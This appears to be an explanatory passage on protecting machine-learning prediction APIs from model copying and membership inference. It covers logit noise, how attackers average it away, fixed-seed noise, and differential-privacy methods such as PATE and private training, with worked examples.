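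*ADS-C* describes the loss of utility to users as exactly zero because the predicted class never changes, but this holds only for customers who ignore the scores. Others would see 0.418 instead of 0.844 for the fox photograph, and the paper acknowledges this drawback for applications such as risk assessment. Repeating a query doesn't help an attacker because the answer is always the same. The main tests used an attacker who trained on the served scores without trying to recover the original ones, and the paper leaves a formal analysis of recovery to future work.

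A provider can also try to prove copying after it happens. *Neural Honeytrace* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shifts the served scores towards a chosen class when an input resembles a secret set of trigger images, and sometimes replaces the answer at random. A copy trained on these answers tends to learn the same behaviour, so the provider can send trigger images to a suspected copy and check its answers.

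Xu and colleagues tested this method against D-DAE, partial Bayes, altered images and label-only training. In every CIFAR-10 copy, at least 36.6% of the trigger images still produced the chosen class. For the bird classifier, they calculate that a provider would need 590 queries to establish ownership in the worst case, compared with 24,156 for the best earlier method. The copies worked well, reaching up to 85.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The method does not work against someone who keeps the copy private, because the provider must be able to query it.

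## Random noise and the attacker who averages it away

Random noise can turn different clean scores into the same served score, so no function can recover the clean score exactly from a single answer. But the attacker can repeat the query, and each new answer combines the same clean score with different noise.

### Noise on the logits

*Caliber*, the defence that Wang and colleagues propose, adds a random number to each logit before softmax. The numbers follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and in the basic version the API draws new ones for every class and every query. Suppose that σ is 1 and a customer sends the fox photograph twice. Its clean logits are 3, 1 and 0, and its clean scores are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042:

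| | Noise | Noisy logits | Served scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| First query | −0.4, 0.9, −0.2 | 2.6, 1.9, −0.2 | 0.642, 0.319, 0.039 |
| Second query | 0.7, −0.5, 0.3 | 3.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.931, 0.038, 0.031 |

The attacker can still reverse softmax, but that only gives them the noisy logits, up to the usual common offset.

Some random changes hide much less. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a defence against adversarial examples, multiplies all the logits in an answer by the same random number, which is the same as using a random temperature for each query. An attacker can still recover the order of the classes and the exact ratio between any two logit gaps from one answer. In the fox example, the gap between fox and dog is always two thirds of the gap between fox and cat.

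### How often the predicted class survives

Noise changes the predicted class when another class overtakes the top one. Let g_j be the gap between the top logit and the logit of class j. If the noise on the top class is σu, class j stays behind as long as its own noise is below g_j + σu. The probability of this is Φ(g_j/σ + u), where Φ is the cumulative function of the normal distribution. Multiplying over all the other classes and averaging over u gives the probability that the top class survives:

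π(σ) = ∫ φ(u) × Φ(g₁/σ + u) × … × Φ(g_(K−1)/σ + u) du

Here φ is the bell curve itself, and the product covers the K − 1 other classes. With two classes, the formula simplifies to Φ(g / (√2 σ)). For the fox photograph, the gaps are 2 and 3, so fox still has the highest score in 91% of answers at σ = 1 and in 69% at σ = 2. Wang and colleagues prove that this probability always falls as σ grows and approaches 1/K, the rate for random guessing.

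Noise reduces a classifier's accuracy more slowly than its agreement with the clean answers, because it sometimes turns a wrong label into the right one. In tests where classifiers kept about 75% of their clean accuracy, the noise changed 42.6% of the predicted labels on CIFAR-100 and 39.1% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions for language models. For the fifth of inputs with the smallest gaps, it changed the most labels, 72.8% on CIFAR-100 and 59.8% on MMLU.

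### Choosing the amount of noise

The same σ can ruin one model and barely affect another, because models differ in the size of their logits. To bring accuracy on the ImageNet photograph collection down to about 50%, Wang and colleagues needed a σ of 4.32 for one network and 2.18 for another. They therefore measure the gap between the top two logits on a sample of inputs, take the median S, and express the noise as

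v = σ² / S²

For a model with a median gap of 3.5, v = 1 means a σ of 3.5. On this scale, different models have similar accuracy curves, which start flat, drop steeply and level off near chance as v increases. A provider can fit the curve to its own model and use it to find the noise that gives a chosen accuracy. The resulting accuracy missed the target by 1.1% on average for 25 combinations of image classifier and dataset, and by 1.4% for eight language models. Using a curve fitted to other models saves work but is less precise, with average errors of 8.8% on CIFAR-100 and 8.2% on MMLU.

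### Averaging repeated answers

Suppose the attacker sends the same input M times and averages each logit. The noise in each answer has variance σ², so the total over M independent answers has variance Mσ². Dividing the total by M divides its variance by M², which leaves σ²/M. The standard deviation therefore shrinks by a factor of √M.

For the fox photograph at σ = 2, the figures are:

| Answers averaged | Standard deviation of each logit | Chance that fox ranks first |
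|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 69% |
| 4 | 1 | 91% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 99.8% |

The attacker should average logits, or logarithms of the scores, instead of the scores themselves. With two classes, a logit gap of 2 and noise of σ = 1 on each logit, the clean top score is 0.88, but the served scores for that class average about 0.82, however many the attacker collects. Softmax flattens out near 1, so noise that lowers a high score changes it more than noise that raises it.

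Wang and colleagues prove that no method of combining the M answers beats averaging in the worst case. The average contains everything the answers reveal about a logit, so the proof has to consider only estimates based on that average. Suppose that the clean logit itself comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance ρ². The best estimate then has an expected squared error of

ρ²σ² / (Mρ² + σ²)

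For every ρ, an attacker's worst-case error is at least this average error. The average error approaches σ²/M as ρ grows, so the worst-case error is at least σ²/M, and plain averaging achieves exactly that.

On typical inputs, an attacker who knows roughly what logits to expect can do better. If ρ and σ are both 2, the formula gives an error of 2 for one answer, half the error from taking the answer at face value. With 16 answers, the error is 0.235, compared with 0.25 from averaging alone, so the prior knowledge barely helps.

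The bound applies only to normally distributed noise, and other kinds can be easier to remove. *bioETH-Beacon* (2026), a system for querying genetic data, can add a random whole number from 0 to 15 to each count. An attacker who repeats the query 20 times and keeps the lowest answer has a 72% chance of getting the exact count, because only one of the answers needs to have zero noise. Averaging the same answers and subtracting the expected noise would typically miss the count by about 1.

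### What repetition gave the attacker

Wang and colleagues tested the averaging attack on a CIFAR-100 classifier trained on half of the standard training images. The attacker queried it with the other 25,000 images and trained a copy on the averaged answers. With enough noise to leave the classifier about 75% of its clean accuracy, the copies' accuracies were:

| Queries per image | Accuracy of the copy |
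|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 54.3% |
| 4 | 56.9% |
| 8 | 59.2% |
| 16 | 60.4% |
| No noise | 60.5% |

Sixteen queries per image removed nearly all of the protection. For 25,000 images, that is 400,000 queries instead of 25,000. At $0.10 per 1,000 queries, the attacker would pay $40 instead of $2.50. Noise that multiplies the cost by 16 may deter someone from copying an expensive service, but it does little to protect a cheap one unless the provider also limits queries.

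Repeating each query also works when the API returns only labels and uses noise to change some of them, because the attacker can take a majority vote. In the same study, 64 queries per image raised the copy's accuracy from 44.9% to 56.0%, compared with 60.5% for a copy trained on clean labels.

*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) proves that, for classifiers with two classes, voting defeats the defence if every answer is right with a probability above one half. The number of times each query must be repeated grows only with the logarithm of the original number of queries, but it can still be large when the probability is close to one half. In an experiment on a linear classifier with 64 features, the attacker needed 900 queries without noise. With 40% of the labels flipped at random, a more efficient method than voting needed 36,546 queries, which cost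 $3.65.

An attacker with plenty of suitable inputs may do better to send new ones than to repeat old ones. *CREDIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) added noise to a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent inputs internally, and gave the attacker a fixed number of queries. The attacker's copy of the model was 73.0% accurate when every query was different, 51.3% when each input was sent twice and 17.2% when each was sent ten times. Shen and colleagues conclude that averaging is impractical, but that doesn't hold for an attacker who has run out of good images and can still send queries, as in the *Caliber* experiment.

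### Fixing the noise for each input

A provider can stop an attacker from averaging away the noise over exact repeats by always adding the same noise to a given input. It computes a seed from the input and uses it to generate the noise, so repeating a query returns the same answer. When Wang and colleagues did this, sixteen queries per image produced a copy with 50.3% accuracy, about the same as one query per image with fresh noise.

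Systems that publish statistics have used this method for years. *RAPPOR* (2014), which collects randomized answers from users, stores a random answer and reuses it, because fresh answers could reveal the truth. In its designers' example, if 75 of 100 fresh answers from one person are "yes", the chance that the truth is "no" is about 10⁻²⁴. Two LinkedIn systems, *PriPeARL* (2018) and *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (2020), calculate the noise's seed from the query and a secret key, so that users can't generate the noise themselves.

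*MemGuard* needs fixed randomness for a different reason. For each input, it randomly returns either the clean confidence vector or one altered version. If it made a new random choice for every query, an attacker who repeated the same input would soon see both vectors. The attacker could then calculate how often MemGuard should return the altered one, compare this with how often each vector appeared, and usually identify the clean vector exactly.

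### Near-duplicate inputs

If the seed depends on the exact input, the attacker can change one pixel of the fox photograph and get completely new noise, while the clean logits stay almost the same. The answers to sixteen such versions are nearly as useful as sixteen answers to the original with fresh noise. Wang and colleagues, whose experiment covers only exact repeats, acknowledge this weakness but say that near-duplicates cost the attacker strictly more. For images the difference may be tiny, since a program can alter a pixel for free and the API charges the same for each query.

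MemGuard rounds the values in an input before calculating the seed, so the smallest edits usually don't change the noise. An attacker can get new noise with larger edits, such as shifting the photograph slightly or mirroring it. If the provider rounds so coarsely that these versions share a seed, photographs of different animals may share one too. An attacker could then cancel some of the noise by comparing the classifier's answers for those photographs.

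A commercial database system called Diffix had a similar problem. It answered questions about groups of people and added noise that depended on a secret value and the wording of each condition in the question. In *When the Signal is in the Noise*, Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018) obtained new noise by adding conditions that made little or no difference to the true answer. They also exploited the part of the noise that depended on which people matched the question. On four datasets, they inferred a private attribute with 93.3% to 97.1% accuracy, using a median of 304 queries per person.

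### Training averages noise too

An attacker who never repeats an input still averages out the noise while training the copy. In the logistic regression example, each answer gives a linear equation for the weights and the constant. With three unknowns, three noisy answers give poor estimates, but the attacker can send 1,000 different inputs and find the weights and constant that best fit all the answers. The errors in different equations partly cancel, and the remaining squared error after n queries shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

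Neural networks show a similar effect. The noise on one fox photograph may raise the cat score and the noise on the next may lower it, while the features that make both animals foxes stay the same. A copy learns the consistent pattern more easily than the random differences. In another *Caliber* experiment, the attacker sent each of the 25,000 images only once:

| | No noise | 85% target | 75% target |
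|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's served labels | 64.0% | 54.3% | 47.2% |
| ResNet-56 copy | 59.7% | 54.2% | 49.3% |
| ResNet-110 copy | 61.0% | 55.1% | 50.2% |
| VGG-16 copy | 60.1% | 56.3% | 51.5% |

At the 75% target, all three copies were more accurate than the answers they were trained on. According to Wang and colleagues, training averaged out some of the noise and recovered about 40% of the accuracy the provider's answers had lost.

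The σ²/M bound applies to someone who wants the clean logits for one particular input, which matters for reconstructing a photograph or testing a single record. It doesn't limit model extraction, because someone copying a model can combine answers from thousands of inputs. Wang and colleagues say that finding a lower limit on the number of queries needed for extraction remains an open problem.

The noise reduced the attacker's gains. In a test on language models, training on 12,042 clean answers to MMLU questions improved three smaller models by 7.0, 3.1 and 3.6 percentage points. With noise at the 75% target, the smallest still gained 2.3 points, but the other two became slightly worse than before training.

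Training across inputs can work even where voting fails. The 2018 study also tested a defence that answers each query with a slightly different, randomly chosen linear classifier. Close to the boundary, about half the labels are wrong, so a majority vote is useless. But an attacker can get a good estimate of the boundary's direction by sending random inputs, flipping the sign of those labelled −1, and averaging the results. A rough copy of the classifier took at most 10,000 queries, and a very precise one took about 10 million.

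### Independent and dependent noise

In *Model Privacy*, Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) analyse this kind of attack mathematically. They measure harm to customers by U, the average squared change in an answer, and protection by the average squared difference between the original function and the attacker's copy. Independent noise harms customers more than it hinders the attacker. If the attacker is copying a linear function, customers get answers with an average squared error of U, while the error in the attacker's copy shrinks to about U/n after n queries.

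The error shrinks more slowly for functions with a more complicated shape. For functions of d inputs with a limit on their steepness, the typical rate is (U/n)^(2/(d+2)), as long as the noise isn't extremely small. With d = 1, U = 1 and n = 10,000 queries, the error is about 0.002, ignoring constant factors.

Noise is harder to average away if the errors in different answers are correlated. Wang, Yang and Ding consider noise whose correlation between answers k queries apart falls off as slowly as k^(−γ), with γ between 0 and 1. After n queries, this adds about U × n^(−γ) to the attacker's error. With γ = 0.2, that is still 0.16 × U after 10,000 queries. In the extreme case, the provider adds the same number to every answer. An attacker who predicts each value by averaging nearby answers then has an error of about U, however many queries they send.

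But adding the same number to every answer is an invertible transform, so it protects the scores only as long as the number stays secret. The result for slowly changing noise assumes that the attacker draws inputs at random. An attacker could instead keep resending one reference input between the others, track how the answers to it drift, and subtract much of that drift from the other answers.

In tests on an unprotected hate-speech detector, 1,000 queries costing $10 gave the attacker a copy with about 90% of the original's performance. Randomly shuffling the scores in some answers made little difference. The defence that worked best, Misleading Shift, adds a constant to the logarithm of the score for the class that appears most often among the queries. Copies trained on these answers put almost every sentence in the same class. Misleading Shift is invertible, like adding 2 to the cat logit,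 so it also relies on secrecy.

### Queries that outweigh the noise

An attacker can also choose queries that make the signal larger than the noise. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) studies a machine-learning contest in which a competitor submits predictions for records with secret labels and receives only the average loss. The organizer adds noise of at most τ in either direction to the loss. The competitor designs predictions for which any two sets of labels would give losses more than 2τ apart, so the noise can't make one set look like another.

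Suppose that there are two records, each labelled 0 or 1, and τ is 0.5. The competitor submits probabilities of 0.109 and 0.015 for label 1. The average losses are:

| True labels | Loss without noise | Range with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.07 | −0.43 to 0.57 |
| 1, 0 | 1.12 | 0.62 to 1.62 |
| 0, 1 | 2.17 | 1.67 to 2.67 |
| 1, 1 | 3.22 | 2.72 to 3.72 |

The ranges don't overlap, so a single answer reveals both labels. If there is more noise, a competitor only needs more extreme probabilities, until the computer can no longer represent them accurately. This limited precision restricts how many labels the competitor can recover from one answer, so recovering the labels of a large dataset takes several queries.

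A user of a classifier API submits inputs instead of predictions, so the attack doesn't carry over directly, but the same idea sometimes works. In the logistic regression example, the first weight is 2 and the constant is 0.5, so the input (1, 0) gives log-odds of 2.5 and (10, 0) gives 20.5. The noise is the same size in both answers. To estimate the weight from the second answer, the attacker subtracts the constant and divides by 10, which also divides the noise by 10. One query at (10, 0) is therefore as informative about the weight as 100 at (1, 0), if the attacker already knows the constant and the API returns enough digits. The provider can prevent this by rejecting inputs outside the normal range.

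### What noise costs customers

*ADS-C* proposes a test for defences of this kind. If the provider loses as much accuracy as the copy, it might as well offer a worse model. In the *Caliber* experiment with the 75% target, the provider's answers lost 16.8 percentage points of accuracy and the copies lost between 8.6 and 10.8, so the defence would fail this test if every customer received the noise.

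Consistent errors can give a better trade-off. A variant of *ADS-C* stops protecting the predicted class on a randomly chosen tenth of inputs, always making the same choice for the same input. On CIFAR-100, the provider lost 6.4 points, while a copy trained on the labels lost 8.5. According to the paper, this is because the copy learns these systematic errors instead of averaging them away.

*Caliber* avoids most of the drawbacks of noise by adding it only for flagged accounts. The defence is only as good as the detector that flags them, because an attacker can compare answers from several accounts to find one that the provider hasn't flagged, then use it.

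Wang and colleagues argue that a provider can flag accounts more readily if the penalty is noise instead of a ban. Doing so would also flag more honest customers by mistake. If a service has a million honest customers and wrongly flags 1% of them, 10,000 receive worse answers. Customers who use full confidence vectors notice the effects of much weaker noise than those who use only labels.

A customer whom the provider wrongly bans finds out immediately, but one who receives noisy scores may not, because *Caliber* aims to keep each answer plausible. A bank could go on blocking legitimate payments without knowing that its fraud scores had become unreliable. Using the same noise every time an input is submitted makes the problem harder to spot, since asking again gives the same wrong answer. Wang and colleagues recommend that providers check whether their detectors flag some groups of customers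 unfairly, offer a way to appeal, and never add the noise in safety-critical uses.

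## Noise with a differential privacy guarantee

Noise such as *Caliber*'s makes attacks harder, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on what an attacker can learn about any one training record. Differential privacy provides such a limit. The provider decides how much one record may affect the output, then calculates how much noise that requires.

### The definition

Two training datasets are neighbours if they differ in exactly one record. For example, one might contain the half-hidden fox photograph where the other contains a different picture. Let M be everything the provider does with the data, including training, up to the output it releases. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours S and S′ and every set E of possible outputs,

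P(M(S) is in E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(S′) is in E) + δ

The datasets are fixed in this definition, as Dong and colleagues point out, so the probabilities come only from the provider's random choices. A deterministic method gives every output a probability of 0 or 1. If replacing one record changed the output, the old output's probability would fall from 1 to 0, which no value of ε allows. Rounding and merging alone therefore can't provide this guarantee unless replacing one record never changes the output.

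A small ε means that one record can hardly change the odds of any output. δ allows for rare exceptions and needs to be very small, because a method that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition even with ε = 0. At δ = 10⁻⁵, it would expose ten people on average in a dataset of a million.

### The limit on membership inference

Someone testing whether the fox photograph was in the training data flags it after some outputs and not after others. If E is the set of outputs that lead them to flag it, the definition becomes

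true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1, δ = 0 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the attacker can identify at most 2.7% of members. Applying the definition to the outputs that the attacker doesn't flag gives a second limit. Together, the two limits cap accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members at 1 − (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε), a formula that Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, use to compare guarantees. With δ = 0, the limits are:

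| ε | Highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 98.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

These limits apply to every record, including the least protected one, even if the attacker knows all the other training records and can train any number of shadow models. With δ = 0, no output can be more than e^ε times as likely with the photograph in the training set as without it. The half-hidden fox in the earlier example had a likelihood ratio of 11, but at ε = 1 it couldn't have exceeded 2.7.

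An ε of 8 guarantees almost no privacy, but it doesn't prove that the model leaks. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas note that models with a large ε often resist practical attacks.

The guarantee is weaker for someone who contributed several records. Replacing each record can multiply the odds by up to e^ε, so replacing k records can multiply them by up to e^(kε). If a face classifier has ε = 1 for each photograph and was trained on 30 photographs of each person, the guarantee for each person has ε = 30. The provider can avoid this by treating all of a person's photographs as one record, which requires more noise.

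### Why later processing can't weaken it

Let g be any calculation on the output M(S) that doesn't use the training data again. The result g(M(S)) falls in a set E exactly when M(S) falls in the set of outputs that g maps into E. The definition of differential privacy covers every set of outputs, so g(M(S)) has the same ε and δ. A restoring network like D-DAE's might estimate the clean scores better, but it can't raise membership inference above the limit set by ε and δ.

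The provider can also process the noisy scores, for instance by replacing negative values with zero, rescaling the vector to sum to one, or rounding it. This keeps the guarantee but can distort the scores. *Bias and Variance of Post-processing in Differential Privacy* (Zhu, Van Hentenryck and Fioretto, 2020) uses census data to show that forcing noisy numbers to be non-negative can bias them. For example, noise would often push a clean score of 0.04 below zero, and replacing those values with zero would raise the average.

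Repeating a query is different, because each new answer uses the training data again.

### Noise on the scores themselves

The sensitivity of an output is the largest total absolute change that replacing one record can cause. Adding Laplace noise with scale sensitivity/ε to each number in the output gives ε-differential privacy. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero, and the average size of the noise equals the scale.

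Replacing a record can change a confidence vector by at most 2 in total, which would happen if all the probability moved from fox to dog. The change is usually far smaller in practice, but the guarantee needs a proven limit. According to Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, researchers have proved tight limits only for restricted kinds of model, such as those with a bowl-shaped training error, not for neural networks in general.

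Without a better limit, ε = 1 requires noise with a scale of 2 on scores between 0 and 1. With this noise added to the fox photograph's scores of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, fox would rank first in only 43% of answers, compared with 33% for guessing.

Linear models do have a provable limit, which van der Maaten and Hannun (2020) used in *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* to add noise to the logits of a handwritten-digit classifier. With basic accounting, the noise has to grow in proportion to the number of answers. Even for only 100 answers in total, the method performed poorly at every privacy level they tested.

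A provider can reduce the sensitivity by splitting the training data among 250 models and averaging their confidence vectors. Each record affects only one model, so it can move the average by at most 2/250, or 0.008. The same limit applies to the share of models that vote for each class. At ε = 1, the noise on a single answer would have a scale of only 0.008. But each model learns from 1/250 of the data, which for CIFAR-10 means 200 images instead of 50,000.

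### What happens over 10,000 answers

Under basic composition, the ε values of separate answers add up, and so do the δ values. If each answer has ε = 1, the total ε after 10,000 answers is 10,000. To keep the total at 1, each answer can have an ε of only 0.0001, and the noise on the average of 250 models then needs a scale of 80.

Gaussian composition gives a lower total. Dong and colleagues measure privacy by a number μ. Detecting a record must be at least as hard as telling, from one draw, whether a number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. The provider adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of sensitivity/μ, where sensitivity now means straight-line distance. The total for n answers is

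μ_total = √(μ₁² + … + μ_n²)

If every answer has the same μ, the combined μ grows with the square root of the number of answers, so 10,000 answers multiply it by only 100. An attacker who averages repeated answers with independent noise reduces the noise by the same factor.

A total of ε = 1 with δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to μ = 0.268, which leaves 0.00268 for each of 10,000 answers. Suppose that all 250 models vote fox, there are three classes, and the API adds noise to the vote counts and returns the class with the highest result. Replacing a record can move one vote, which changes two counts by 1 each:

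| | Limit per answer | Noise on each count | Chance that the API returns fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | ε = 0.0001 | Laplace, scale 20,000 | 34% |
| Gaussian composition | μ = 0.00268 | Normal, standard deviation 528 | 47% |

Gaussian composition needs far less noise, but even when the models vote unanimously, the noisy result is the right label less than half the time. With 2,500 models, the noise would almost never change the result of a unanimous vote, but each model would learn from only 20 CIFAR-10 images.

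The limit of 10,000 answers applies to all customers together, because they could share what they receive. Once they have used it up, the provider has to stop answering or accept a weaker guarantee.

### Private prediction and PATE

Adding noise to the answers of ordinary models is called private prediction. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, found a way around its query limit. Their method, Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), has four steps:

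1. Split the private data into separate parts and train one model, called a teacher, on each.
2. Ask the teachers to classify an unlabelled public input, add Laplace noise to the vote counts, and keep the class with the highest result.
3. Repeat this for a limited number of public inputs, and train a new model, the student, on those labels.
4. Serve only the student to customers.

With a noise scale of 20, each label has a differential privacy guarantee of ε = 0.1. If 250 teachers split 200, 30 and 20 between fox, dog and cat, the noise changes the winner less than 0.1% of the time. If they split 130, 110 and 10, dog wins about 28% of the time.

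For 100 labels, basic composition gives a total ε of 10, and a tighter theorem gives 5.8 with δ = 10⁻⁵. For 1,000 labels, they give 100 and about 26, the latter with δ = 10⁻⁶. Papernot and colleagues reduced the totals to 2.04 and 8.19 by counting less privacy loss when the teachers largely agree, since one teacher could then hardly change the result. The students were 98.0% accurate on handwritten digits with ε = 2.04, and 90.7% accurate on photographs of house numbers with ε = 8.19.

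The student only processes labels that already contain noise, so it can answer any number of queries with full confidence vectors without weakening the privacy guarantee. The guarantee holds even against someone who has the student's parameters.

*Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a later version of the method that labels an input only when the teachers' votes are confident, which uses less of the privacy budget to train a similar student. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) compares noise distributions for the vote and finds that the normal distribution is close to the best.

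### Private training

The other workable approach is to add noise during training. In differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), the provider takes a small random batch of records and calculates how each one would change the model's parameters. It shrinks any change longer than a fixed length, sums the changes, adds normally distributed noise, and updates the model. The fixed length limits how much one record can affect each update, and the noise hides that effect.

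The privacy loss accumulates over training steps, so the total is fixed when training ends. Predictions are post-processing of the trained model, so customers can send unlimited queries and receive exact scores without increasing it.

### Comparing the two routes

In the 2020 experiments on handwritten digits, with ε = 1 and δ = 0, voting among 256 models was the most accurate method for up to about 80 answers, beyond which a private training method did better. With δ = 10⁻⁵, two private training methods matched or beat voting for any number of answers.

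*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) cites research in which PATE outperformed DP-SGD at the same privacy level. This needn't contradict the earlier result, because PATE trains a student on public data, whereas the 2020 experiments used the vote to answer customers directly.

Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas tested direct voting on six classification tasks, with a total of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. They tried between 25 and 500 models and used the best number for each test without counting the privacy cost of choosing it. Accuracy still fell to the level of guessing on every task as the number of answers grew. They compare this with the best published results for private training, which for CIFAR-10 are:

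| Method | ε | Number of answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No guarantee | Unlimited | 97.4% |
| Direct voting | 1 | Limited | Falls towards 10% |
| Private training from scratch | 1 | Unlimited | 72.3% |
| Private training after public pre-training | 1 | Unlimited | 94.7% |

Private training is therefore the better choice for a busy API, especially if the provider can start from a model trained on public images. The 94.7% result came from a model first trained on ImageNet, and the privacy guarantee doesn't cover those images. On CIFAR-100, private training from scratch reached only 43.3% at ε = 3, compared with 84.0% for ordinary training.

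The same paper proposes a different guarantee, PAC privacy. Its method answers CIFAR-10 queries with 87.8% accuracy and limits membership inference to 51.1% accuracy after a million queries. The provider trains 128 models on random subsets, each about half of the data, and secretly chooses one to answer queries. It adds noise according to how much the models' answers differ. If all the models return the same label, that label reveals nothing about which one the provider chose, so it needs no noise.

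This guarantee is weaker than differential privacy, which holds for every possible dataset. It assumes that the provider drew the training data at random from the 128 subsets, and it holds only on average over that draw. The 87.8% is therefore not directly comparable with the 72.3% from private training.

Confidence scores also needed much more noise than labels in the experiment. With the strictest limit per answer, adding noise to the confidence vectors instead of the labels reduced accuracy from 87.8% to 33.4%. Even when the models agree on a label, their scores differ slightly, and the noise has to hide those differences.

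### The "one parameter" defence

Ye, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *One Parameter Defense*, add noise directly to confidence vectors and prove that the result is differentially private. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 at the midpoints between neighbouring scores, so that each score has its own interval.
2. In each interval, choose one of five evenly spaced values at random, favouring those close to the clean score.
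3. Multiply the chosen values by ε/2 and apply softmax.

For clean scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the intervals meet at 0.5. If the random choices are 0.9 and 0.4, then at ε = 1 the served scores are 0.562 and 0.438.

The proof treats the confidence vector as the dataset. Two vectors are neighbours if they differ by at most 1 in total and have the same intervals, whereas neighbours in the training data would be two datasets that differ in one record. The guarantee limits how well an attacker can tell neighbouring vectors apart. Ye, Shen and colleagues state that it protects confidence vectors and not the training data.

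The method can't give the usual differential privacy guarantee for training records, because it never changes the order of the classes. If replacing one training record changes the predicted class from fox to dog, the probability that fox ranks first falls from 1 to 0. The same argument applies to MemGuard, ModelGuard and any other defence that always preserves the predicted class.

Even for confidence vectors, the guarantee can be weak. The privacy loss per answer is ε times the number of classes, so with ten classes and ε = 2 it is 20. The paper gives a formula for how often a user may repeat a query. With ten classes, ε = 0.1 and a total limit of 5, the formula allows about 429 repeats, but basic composition allows only 5. The formula limits the average loss, which can be small even when the worst-case loss is large, so it doesn't establish the guarantee it is meant to preserve.

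On Fashion-MNIST, the defence reduced the accuracy of two membership attacks from about 70% to between 50% and 53%. But the classifier was 99.7% accurate on its training records and 92.7% on new ones, so the gap attack, which uses only labels, would be right 53.5% of the time with or without the defence.

Ye, Shen and colleagues also tried to train a model inversion attack on the altered vectors, but the training didn't converge. This is weak evidence of protection, because with ten classes and ε = 0.1, every score lies between 0.095 and 0.105, and a network may struggle to tell the vectors apart. An attacker could take the logarithm of each score and multiply it by 20 before training, which would reverse the softmax step except for a constant added to every score in a vector.

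### What the guarantee doesn't cover

Differential privacy for training records doesn't prevent an attacker from copying the model. An attacker can solve for the parameters of a privately trained logistic regression just as before, and the copy has the same privacy guarantee as the original. PATE relies on copying, since the student learns to imitate the teachers from their noisy votes. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas similarly used their own method to collect 210,000 private labels for ImageNet photographs, then trained a student on the 40% that passed a confidence test. The student was 91.9% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.8% for the service that supplied the labels.

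The guarantee also doesn't cover the inputs that customers send. If someone posts the scores for a photograph of their face, an attacker may still be able to reconstruct the photograph, even if the classifier was trained with differential privacy.

Differential privacy also does not hide facts about a whole population. Dong and colleagues describe publishing a group's average cholesterol level with enough noise to hide any one person's level, but not so much that the average becomes useless. If a private study found that smokers tend to have high cholesterol, an insurer could draw conclusions about a smoker who never took part. Similarly, a privately trained classifier of chest X-rays can reveal what a typical case of pneumonia looks like, because it has to learn that to make a diagnosis.
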